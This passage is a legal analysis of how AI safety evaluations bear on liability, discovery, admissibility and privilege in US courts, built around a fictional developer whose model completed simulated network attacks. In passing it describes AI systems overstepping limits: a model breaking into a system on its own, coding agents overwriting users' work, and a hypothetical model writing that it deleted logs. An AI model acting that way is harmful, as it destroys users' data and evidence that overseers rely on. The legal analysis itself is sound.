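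The calculation assumes that the safeguard would prevent the attack completely. If identity checks would stop only a quarter of such attacks, they would save an expected $1.25 million even at a 1% probability of attack, and Larkfield would not be required to adopt them. The probability is also much harder to estimate than the table makes it look. A model's chance of causing a real attack depends partly on who uses it, what they want and how well their targets are defended, so a model that completes three of ten simulated attacks does not have a 30% chance of causing a real one. At trial, each side would probably hire an expert to argue for a different estimate.

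California judges normally tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, rather than giving them Hand's formula. Jurors may dislike a company that put a price on safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a 13-year-old passenger suffered severe burns when a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was weak, and fixes would have cost a few dollars per car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An evaluation that shows a model's weakness could be used as evidence in the same way as those crash tests, especially if managers had rejected a cheap fix.

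A plaintiff would still face other obstacles. It would have to prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented its injury, and Larkfield would blame the hacker who chose to commit a crime. Larkfield couldn't make that argument if the model broke into a system on its own during a test. Financial losses can also be hard to recover. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses sue in negligence for purely economic losses after a huge gas leak. The same rule could bar a claim by a company that lost only revenue in an AI-assisted attack.

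Compliance with SB 53 would not protect Larkfield from a negligence claim. The Act's duties add to those in other laws, and the Legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That finding creates no duty by itself, but a plaintiff would quote it.

### Design defects and failures to warn

Product liability focuses more on the product than on the company's behaviour. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff in California can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

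Few people have settled expectations about how an AI agent should behave on a network, so most cases about frontier models would probably depend on risks and benefits. Evaluations would provide evidence of both. Larkfield's test suggests that its model could help an attacker, and the engineer's memo describes an alternative design with identity checks. Larkfield could answer with tests showing how much the model helps people defend networks, or how many honest customers the checks would block.

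US courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT is a defective product, but The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* notes that product liability law developed around physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed some product claims against a chatbot company to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The European Union has legislated that software is a product. Product liability claims also fit poorly when a model causes harm during an internal test, because the company hasn't yet supplied it to anyone.

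A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court limited strict liability for failure to warn to risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. If a company's own evaluation measured a risk, the company can hardly claim that nobody could have known about it.

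Warnings are most useful when they help the person who reads them. A notice that a model is good at hacking will not discourage hackers, but customers would want to know that a coding agent might delete their work. OpenAI built a test of whether its coding models avoid destructive actions such as overwriting a user's changes, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 88%. If a customer lost valuable files, one issue would be whether OpenAI had warned users clearly enough. Publishing the score in a system card would help, but a court might expect a warning inside the product, where customers would see it.

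### Public nuisance and unfair competition

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety, that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Officials can ask a court to order the responsible party to stop it or clean it up, without having to represent a particular victim.

Courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct. An evaluation could show that a developer released a model it knew was dangerous. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. Other states have been less willing to extend nuisance law. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company's marketing and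 sale of opioids, partly because the company had no control over the drugs after selling them. Developers that run a model on their own servers would find that argument harder to use, since they can monitor customers and cut off their access.

California's Unfair Competition Law is broader still. It covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and each word supports a separate claim:

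- *Unlawful* practices are those that break another law. If Larkfield misreported its test in violation of SB 53, the attorney general could try to use that violation here as well.
- *Unfair* practices need not break any other law. Courts have used several tests, one of which weighs the harm to victims against the reasons for the practice.
- *Fraudulent* practices are those likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. An advertisement calling Larkfield's model "unable to attack networks" would be an easy case.

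The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, the amount California is now requesting from each defendant in its suit against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that maximum, 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California court counted each misleading communication about pelvic mesh implants as a separate violation, and the company owed about $302 million.

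Private parties who have lost money or property because of the practice can also sue under this law, but only for an injunction or their money back, not for penalties or damages. It is uncertain whether they could base such a claim on SB 53. The Act reserves its own penalty for the attorney general, but it also includes a clause preserving remedies under existing law. *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) would help them, because the California Supreme Court allowed an unfair competition claim based on a banking statute that private parties could not enforce directly.

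### Reasonable care and bans on deployment

Legislators in California and New York have tried to go beyond disclosure and directly regulate the release of dangerous models. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

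SB 1047 would also have told courts to judge a developer's care by factors including the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had evaluated the risks. A weak protocol would therefore have counted against the developer. Under SB 53, a weak protocol would make compliance easier because the developer would have promised less.

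The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban focused on how much risk remained at release, whereas SB 1047 focused on how carefully the developer had acted. If Larkfield had tested carefully but badly underestimated the danger, it would have had a good defence under SB 1047 and a weaker one in New York.

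Supporters of SB 1047 argued that the bill required little more of developers than negligence law already did. But negligence law usually provides a remedy only after somebody is hurt, and the victim may not be able to trace the injury to a model or afford to sue. A statutory duty would let the attorney general seek a court order before a disaster. It would also address a gap in disclosure laws, which can allow a company to accurately report an alarming result and then release the model anyway.

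Critics answered that developers cannot control how others use a general-purpose tool, particularly if its weights are public. They also objected that nobody knew what "reasonable care" required in such a young industry. Courts regularly apply that phrase to new technologies, so its vagueness is not a decisive objection. But hospitals and car makers can draw on decades of accidents and professional standards, while frontier developers have much less to go on. The New York ban would have made this problem worse, because a company would have had to decide before release whether an uncertain risk was unreasonable, with no agreed way to measure it.

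Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models by size and cost, which could give the public false confidence about smaller ones, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers models by size but contains no general duty of reasonable care. New York removed the RAISE Act's deployment ban when it rewrote the law in March 2026. In both states, a claim that a developer was careless in releasing a model now depends mainly on general law.

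## Discovery and admissibility compared

Discovery is much broader in scope than admissibility. Under Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff can obtain relevant, proportionate and nonprivileged material even if it would be inadmissible at trial. A plaintiff might therefore obtain the fictional Larkfield's evaluation report but be unable to show it to a jury.

Judges have applied the federal rules this way almost from the start. In *Lewis v. United Air Lines Transport Corporation* (D. Conn. 1939), the judge allowed an examination of a whole aircraft engine, not just one cylinder. He wrote that the examination would work as discovery "even if it produces no testimony directly admissible".

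### Relevance and proportionality

Relevance depends on what the parties have alleged. Suppose a hacker uses Larkfield's model to break into a business's network, and the business sues Larkfield for negligence. The simulated network attack is plainly relevant, because it bears on what Larkfield knew about the danger. Larkfield's tests of whether the model can help someone grow a virus probably aren't. But if Larkfield defends itself by describing its whole testing programme as careful, it makes those tests relevant too.

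The judge then has to decide whether the request is proportional. The text of the rule, in University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, lists six factors:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- each side's resources
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues
- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

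The access factor would favour the business, because nobody outside Larkfield has the transcripts. If the business asked for the transcripts of every test Larkfield had ever run, burden would favour Larkfield, since its lawyers would have to check them all for privileged material. A judge could order Larkfield to produce the ten transcripts from the network test and deny the rest of the request.

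Lawyers sometimes cite an older formula, under which discovery must be "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence. Butler Snow's *Scope of Discovery* (2015) recounts the explanation given by the committee that drafts the civil rules: this wording only stopped parties from withholding relevant material because it was inadmissible, and never defined the scope of discovery. The wording was removed from Rule 26 in December 2015, but EDRM's *Reasonably Calculated to Lead to Discovery of Admissible Evidence* found a federal court in Pennsylvania still using it in 2024.

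California's state courts still use the old formula. Under section 2017.010, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, a party can obtain anything relevant to the *subject matter* of the case that is either admissible or reasonably calculated to lead to admissible evidence. This is wider than the federal rule, because the material doesn't have to relate to a particular claim or defence. The business might get Larkfield's virus tests in a California court by arguing that they show how the company generally responds to bad results.

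California judges also resolve most doubts in favour of discovery, especially early in a case, according to a tentative ruling in *Rodriguez vs General Motors LLC* (Trellis). But they must limit discovery when the burden is too great (Micheli, 2026, *Scope of Civil Discovery*). The state standard will matter in the suit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court (tv3.lt, *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*).

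### Why a private party has to sue first

A private party can't use discovery until it has filed a complaint, and in federal court it normally has to wait until the two sides have met to plan the case. The complaint also has to survive a motion to dismiss. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make their claim plausible, and that a plaintiff who offers only conclusions can't get discovery.

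The hacked business needs facts about Larkfield's conduct to avoid dismissal, but Larkfield has most of them. A system card or a transparency report might supply enough of them, which is one way disclosure laws help private plaintiffs even when those laws give them no right to sue.

Rule 27 lets a person take testimony before a lawsuit, but only to preserve it for a case that they expect to bring and cannot bring yet. Federal judges generally refuse to let people use the rule to find out whether they have a claim, and California's discovery code expressly forbids taking pre-suit testimony for that purpose.

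An agency can demand records without first filing a lawsuit. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded incident records from OpenAI and Anthropic during its investigation. If an agency later sues, it already has the documents it collected and can use discovery to get more. The defendant can then also use discovery against the agency, which it could not do during the investigation.

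Once a case is under way, either side can also subpoena people who are not part of it. The business could subpoena an outside testing firm's records of Larkfield's model, although judges try to protect outsiders from undue expense.

### The ChatGPT logs

The copyright suits against OpenAI in New York show how judges apply these rules to an AI company's records. The New York Times, other news organisations and a group of authors wanted users' conversations with ChatGPT, to examine how it used their work. A dispute over safety evaluation transcripts would raise similar problems, because both kinds of record are sensitive and can be enormous, and usually only the defendant has them.

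OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). It proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, but it wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She found that OpenAI had not explained why its users' privacy was at risk when the court had already issued a protective order (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025)).

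OpenAI (2025) objected to the order before the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld it on 5 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported that he agreed Wang had weighed privacy against relevance. Conversations that contained none of the plaintiffs' work were still relevant, because they could help OpenAI's defence. By the same reasoning, Larkfield would have to produce the seven runs in which its model failed along with the three in which it succeeded.

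The ruling is a weaker precedent than National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) suggests by calling it a significant victory for the plaintiffs. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein asked only whether Wang's orders were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law". Another judge could reasonably let a developer search its own records first.

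In March 2026, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce portions of its president's journal and another 88 million logs from before it added a filter that stops ChatGPT from repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). A plaintiff in a safety case would probably request tests from before the developer added a safeguard, because they show what the model could do without it. A court might also order the developer to produce executives' private notes about launch decisions.

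Such requests can also fail. In *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs*, Wang (2025) denied OpenAI and Microsoft's request for all of the Times staff's conversations with an AI tool called ChatExplorer.

#### Protective orders

A protective order limits what the parties may do with material they get in discovery. Under Rule 26(c), a judge who finds good cause can forbid a disclosure entirely or let a company reveal a trade secret only in a specified way. Many orders include an "attorneys' eyes only" category, which keeps documents from the opposing company's own staff. Parties often disagree about what belongs in it. In July 2025, the parties in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* were arguing about OpenAI's use of the label (Wang, 2025).

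Larkfield's transcripts might contain working attack code, which would be dangerous if it leaked. A judge could allow the business's experts to read them only on an isolated computer at Larkfield's office, as judges often do with source code in patent cases. That option weakens any argument that evaluation records are too dangerous to produce at all.

#### The duty to preserve

A company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If electronic records are lost for good because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, Rule 37(e) lets a federal judge order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable, or enter judgment against the company without a trial, only if there is proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the records.

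The plaintiffs in the OpenAI case first raised the deletion of ChatGPT logs with the court in January 2025. OpenAI called a preservation order disproportionate and contrary to its data retention policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Wang (2025) issued one anyway in May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, and Stein refused to overrule her. For several months, OpenAI had to keep conversations it would normally have deleted.

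Larkfield may be free to delete its test transcripts after 30 days if it has no reason to expect a lawsuit, since SB 53 sets no period for keeping them. Once it learns that a hacker has used its model against the business, it should stop deleting them. The business would have little remedy for transcripts deleted a week earlier.

### Relevance and unfair prejudice at trial

Suppose the business has sued Larkfield in federal court and now wants the jury to see the evaluation report. As the party offering the evidence, the business has to persuade the judge that the report is admissible. It usually has to prove any facts this depends on by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the committee wants to write that standard into Rule 104.

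The report easily meets Rule 401's low bar for relevance if the business offers it to show that Larkfield knew its model could sometimes complete a network attack. It is much weaker proof that the model did what the hacker needed, because the simulation may not have resembled the business's network.

Courts have dealt with this difference in product cases. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a case about a helicopter crash, the federal appeals court in Denver said that a party using other incidents to prove that a product is dangerous must show that they closely resemble the accident. The standard is looser if the party uses them only to show that the manufacturer had notice of a problem. The same approach would suit evaluations. The business could use a rather artificial test to prove that Larkfield had notice of a danger, but it would need a realistic one to prove that the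 model helped cause the break-in.

Larkfield could still ask the judge to exclude the report under Rule 403 as unfairly prejudicial, because jurors might treat three successes in ten as a 30% chance of disaster. Even a judge who shared that worry might admit the report and instruct the jury to consider it only as evidence of what Larkfield knew. Larkfield might also offer to concede that knowledge, which would make the report less necessary as evidence and give the judge a better reason to exclude it.

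### Safeguards that came after the attack

A month after the attack, Larkfield starts checking users' identities. Rule 407 stops the business from using this change to prove that Larkfield was negligent, that its product was defective or that it should have given a warning. In *Mackerer v. New York Cent. R* (1940), a railroad case that predates the rule, the Eastern District of New York explained that a defendant might hesitate to make repairs if jurors would hear about them. The court also recognised that questioning before trial can reach further, so a plaintiff may learn in discovery about a repair that it cannot prove to the jury.

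The rule has some large gaps. It covers only measures a company takes after the injury, so it would not protect the engineer's memo, which she wrote before the model's release. If the hacker attacked two businesses and Larkfield added identity checks between the attacks, the second business could use the change as evidence, but the first normally could not. Even the first could use it if Larkfield claimed identity checks were technically impossible.

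Courts disagree about whether Rule 407 covers a company's investigation of what went wrong. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), the First Circuit held that the rule bars evidence of the repair but not of the company's analysis of the accident. The Ninth Circuit read the rule more broadly in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), treating a police department's internal investigation and disciplinary proceedings as remedial measures. A developer that studies a break-in and publishes a frank account of its mistakes would prefer the Ninth Circuit's approach.

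California's equivalent, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, protects less. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed an accident on an aluminium gearbox, and the manufacturer later switched to a stronger metal. The California Supreme Court held that section 1151 did not apply to a strict liability claim, so the jury could hear about the switch. The court doubted that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous and risk many more lawsuits just to keep a repair out of evidence.

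### Larkfield's own words

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Judges exclude it unless a rule allows it. The memo in which Larkfield's engineer proposed identity checks looks like hearsay if the business uses it to prove that the model was unsafe without them. It is not hearsay if the business uses it only to show that managers had received a warning, because the warning matters whether or not the engineer was right.

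In federal court the business can probably use the memo for both purposes. Rule 801(d)(2) allows statements by an opposing party, including an employee's statements about her work while she still has the job. The rule doesn't require the company to have authorized the engineer to speak for it. This makes candid internal documents very valuable to plaintiffs.

California's rule is narrower. Under section 1222 of its Evidence Code, the company must have authorised the person to make statements on its behalf about the subject. A chief safety officer would often qualify, but a junior engineer might not. In a California court, the business might therefore have to use the memo to show notice, or find another exception to the hearsay rule.

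Rule 801(d)(2) covers a statement only when it is offered against the party that made it. If Larkfield wants the jury to believe a reassuring evaluation, it needs another basis for admitting that evaluation.

#### Business and public records

Larkfield could offer the report under Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. It would have to show that someone with knowledge made the report at about the time of the test, that Larkfield regularly keeps reports of this kind, and that making them is its normal practice. A routine pre-release evaluation would usually qualify for the exception, though the business could still keep the report out by showing that it is untrustworthy.

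A judge could, however, exclude a report that Larkfield wrote after the break-in. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad wanted to use a statement that a train driver had given his employers about a collision. The driver had died before the trial. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a business record, because reports like it were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading". Much the same reasoning could apply to a developer's polished account of an incident.

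Rule 803(8) covers public records. In a civil case, it lets in factual findings from a public body's legally authorized investigation, unless the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988) extended this to an investigator's opinions and conclusions when they rest on a factual investigation. The jury in that case had seen a Navy report that gave an opinion on the most probable cause of a training crash. If a federal agency investigated Larkfield's model and concluded that its safeguards were weak, the business might be able to use that conclusion.

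The public-records exception in Rule 803(8) does not cover reports by private testing groups such as METR, because these groups are not public bodies. Their reports might still be admissible against a developer that has adopted the findings, for example by endorsing them in a system card. Merely citing the report might not be enough.

Another change could help a party that calls an outside tester as a witness. At present, a witness's earlier statement that contradicts her testimony can be used to prove what it asserts only if she made it under oath at a trial, hearing or deposition, unless another exception applies. A proposed amendment to Rule 801(d)(1)(A) would drop the oath requirement. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) gave 1 December 2026 as the amendment's planned effective date, subject to final approval. If a tester criticised Larkfield's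 safeguards in an email and then praised them in court, the amendment could allow the jury to rely on the email as evidence of the safeguards' flaws.

#### What the model wrote

The model's output is not ordinary hearsay, because no person made the statement. Furman also thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit for AI output, since the rule is meant to make witnesses face cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model. If a transcript shows the model writing "I deleted the logs", the business could use it as a record of what the system produced, but would need other proof, such as the test server's records, that the logs were gone.

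The business also has to show that the transcript is authentic. That is usually easy, because Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is genuine. An engineer could explain how the test system recorded each command. Under Rule 901(b)(9), one way to meet the requirement is to describe a process and show that it produces an accurate result. Critics say this provision confuses authenticity with reliability, and an authentic transcript can come from a badly designed test. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* considers what would happen if the rule-makers abolished the provision.

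### Experts and the limits of a score

Few jurors could work out what a score on a simulated network means, so both sides would probably call experts. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has stated that the party must show that each of these is more likely than not.

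Larkfield's test gives an expert little data. For three successes in ten independent runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. An expert could safely tell the jury that the model can sometimes complete this attack, but saying that the rate is 30% would overstate what the test can show.

It is harder for an expert to draw conclusions about the real break-in from the simulation. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony, writing that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. Larkfield would argue that there is a similar gap if an expert reasons directly from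 a simulated network to the business's real one. The business's expert would have a better answer if the hacker's conversations with the model showed it performing the same steps as in the simulation.

These requirements apply to Larkfield too. If its expert testified that the model was below a safe threshold, the business could ask how Larkfield chose that threshold and whether anyone had checked it against real attacks. In federal court, a hired expert must also give the other side a written report of her opinions and the data she considered, normally at least 90 days before trial. An expert who relied on the evaluation would therefore have to disclose how she used it, and the business could challenge that use.

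California judges make a similar check. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's Supreme Court told them to exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly covers a human expert who relies on an AI system, but its application is less clear when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without calling an expert. The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707 to apply the same reliability requirements to such "machine-generated" evidence.

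Rule 707 would matter more for some evaluation records than for others. A transcript mainly records what the tested model did, so it is closer to a video than to an expert opinion. But developers also use AI models to grade transcripts, for instance by labelling each run deceptive or honest. If the business offered those labels to prove that Larkfield's model was deceptive, it would be using the grader much like an expert witness, and the rule would require it to show that the grader's method was reliable.

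The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took public comments until February 2026 (Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered the problem. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried that the wording would apply to ordinary evidence such as location data and surveillance footage.

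In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added a requirement to notify the other side. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reached its result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee decided not to publish this draft and to consult specialists first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

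The specialists met the committee on 15 October 2026 and had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). For now, a judge who doubts an AI grader has to rely on existing rules, including Rules 403 and 901.

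### Mandatory reports that stay out of court

Congress sometimes requires people to report safety problems but bars plaintiffs from using the reports. The usual reason is that people may report less candidly if they expect their reports to be used in a lawsuit.

Railroads have to file accident reports with the federal government, but under 49 U.S.C. 20903 nobody may use those reports in a suit for damages over the matters they mention. A similar law, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars any part of the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a plane crash or other transport accident from being evidence in a suit for damages arising from that accident. The Board's regulations distinguish this report, which includes the Board's view of the probable cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit.

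The highway statute, 23 U.S.C. 409, is stricter because it blocks discovery as well as use at trial. It protects data that states and local governments compile or collect to identify dangerous roads for certain federal safety programmes. *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) arose after Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a crash at an intersection in Washington State. The county, which had applied for federal money to make the intersection safer, refused to release accident records.

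The Supreme Court upheld the statute but read it narrowly. The county's public works department could withhold its copy of an accident report if it had collected the report for the funding application, but the sheriff, who had collected the same report for law enforcement, could not withhold his office's copy. The Court reasoned that Congress had not meant to take away evidence that plaintiffs would have had without the funding programme.

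Medical device law requires hospitals and other facilities that use devices to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Under 21 U.S.C. 360i(b)(3), these reports are inadmissible in civil cases between private parties unless the person who made the report knew it contained false information. The bar does not cover manufacturers' reports. Federal regulations provide only that a manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. A frontier developer reporting on its own model is more like a manufacturer than a hospital, so device law is a poor precedent for giving developers full protection.

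SB 53 contains no such bar. Its confidentiality rules do not stop a plaintiff from obtaining Larkfield's own copies of its incident reports in discovery or offering them at trial. The New York and Illinois laws do not appear to include a bar either. (Federal law does protect some submissions about critical infrastructure.)

If a legislature wanted to add such a bar, it could follow *Guillen* by protecting the report to the state while leaving Larkfield's original transcripts available. Otherwise, a company could shield unfavorable facts by putting them in a mandatory report. The legislature would also have to decide whether the bar applied to the attorney general. The railroad, transport and highway statutes cover suits for damages, so a bar worded the same way might not stop California from using an incident report to seek a civil penalty.

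### Five documents compared

The table assumes that the business sues Larkfield in federal court over the hacker's attack, that the attack was serious enough for Larkfield to report it under SB 53, and that no privilege applies.

| Document | Can the business obtain it? | Is it admissible against Larkfield? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report showing three successes in ten | Yes, in discovery | Probably | To show what Larkfield knew; an expert would have to connect it to the real attack |
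| Transcripts of the ten runs | Yes, probably under a protective order | Probably, once a witness shows they are authentic | To show what the model did in the test |
| Engineer's memo proposing identity checks | Yes, in discovery | Probably | To show that managers had a warning and knew of a possible safeguard |
| Records of identity checks added after the attack | Yes, in discovery | Not to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning | To show that the checks were feasible, if Larkfield denies it |
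| Confidential incident report to California | Yes, from Larkfield in discovery, but not through a public-records request | Probably, since SB 53 does not bar it | To show what Larkfield told the state and when |

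## Privilege for internal safety evaluations

The fictional company Larkfield probably could not use privilege to withhold the report on its simulated network attack. US law protects legal advice and preparation for lawsuits, but Larkfield ran the test to decide whether its model was ready for release. A company has a better claim when its lawyers order a test because they expect a lawsuit, but courts often reject that claim if the company needed the results for its business anyway.

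### Communications with lawyers

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The leading case on companies' privilege is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid government officials to secure business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to its managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other employees. The company voluntarily reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gave the tax authorities a copy of its report. The tax authorities then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

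A federal appeals court held that the privilege covered only employees senior enough to act on the lawyers' advice. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because junior employees often have the facts that a company's lawyers need. It stressed that Upjohn's employees had answered questions about their own work, on their superiors' orders, so that the company could get legal advice, and that the company had kept the answers confidential.

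A junior Larkfield engineer who explains a test to the company's lawyer could therefore be covered. But the privilege protects communications, not the facts in them. In *Upjohn*, the government could still question the employees, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them. A business suing Larkfield could likewise ask the engineer under oath how many of the ten runs succeeded. It could also get her memo proposing identity checks, because she wrote that to persuade managers, and sending a lawyer a copy would not change its purpose. (In EU competition investigations, the privilege does not extend to in-house lawyers.)

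Courts disagree about when privilege covers communications that have both legal and business purposes. The Ninth Circuit requires legal advice to be the primary purpose, while the D.C. Circuit held in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) that legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes of an internal investigation. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Ninth Circuit's approach, and industry groups filed briefs, including the securities trade group SIFMA's *Amicus Brief on In re Grand Jury* (2022). The Court dismissed the case in January 2023 without deciding it.

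California courts decide whether attorney-client privilege applies by looking at the dominant purpose of the relationship between the lawyer and the client. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the state's Supreme Court protected a lawyer's entire opinion letter, including the facts in it. It also held that a judge could not order Costco to show the court the letter to determine whether it was privileged. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal courts also apply state privilege law to claims based on state law, such as negligence.

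### Documents prepared for a lawsuit

Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representative, such as a lawyer or consultant, prepares in anticipation of litigation. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), reasoning that lawyers would stop writing things down if their opponents could demand their notes. Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now codifies it for federal courts.

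Work-product protection is weaker than attorney-client privilege. An opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the document and that getting the equivalent another way would cause undue hardship. Lawyers' own thoughts get more protection, and in *Upjohn* the Court held that the usual showing of need was not enough to obtain a lawyer's interview notes. It also held that the doctrine applies to a tax summons, so a company can use it before anyone has sued.

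Most companies that face lawsuits would have investigated the problem anyway. Many federal courts therefore ask whether the company prepared a document "because of" expected litigation, and whether it would have written much the same document otherwise. In the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, litigation must be the "primary motivating purpose". The company must prove that the document meets the test.

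### The data-breach reports

Disputes over data breaches are the nearest precedent for privilege over safety evaluations. After a breach, a company needs technical experts to find out what went wrong and lawyers to prepare for lawsuits, and it often has the lawyers hire the experts. In three well-known cases, courts ruled that the experts' reports were not protected.

Capital One already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant when the bank confirmed a breach in July 2019. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and all three signed a new agreement for the same services, now under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise. The report then went to the bank's legal department, its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

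The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to produce the report in June 2020. The judge accepted that the bank had expected lawsuits but found it had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without them. Capital One had paid Mandiant's retainer from a fund for "business critical" expenses, and only later relabelled other payments as legal costs. The report's wide distribution also helped show that the bank needed it for business and regulatory reasons, though distribution alone did not destroy the protection.

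Clark Hill, a law firm, tried to avoid this problem by claiming that it had run two investigations. After hackers attacked it in September 2017, its outside lawyers hired the consultancy Duff & Phelps, while its usual security vendor, eSentire, supposedly investigated for business purposes. A client whose information had leaked sued and asked for the Duff & Phelps report. In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found little evidence that eSentire had conducted a separate investigation. Clark Hill itself had said that its understanding of the attack came solely from its outside lawyers and their consultants.

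The report had gone to some of Clark Hill's leaders, its IT staff and the FBI, and it contained pages of advice on tightening security. Boasberg also rejected a claim of attorney-client privilege. That privilege can extend to an expert who helps a lawyer understand the client's information, such as an accountant who explains tax records. But Boasberg concluded that Clark Hill had wanted the consultants' cybersecurity expertise rather than its lawyers' legal advice.

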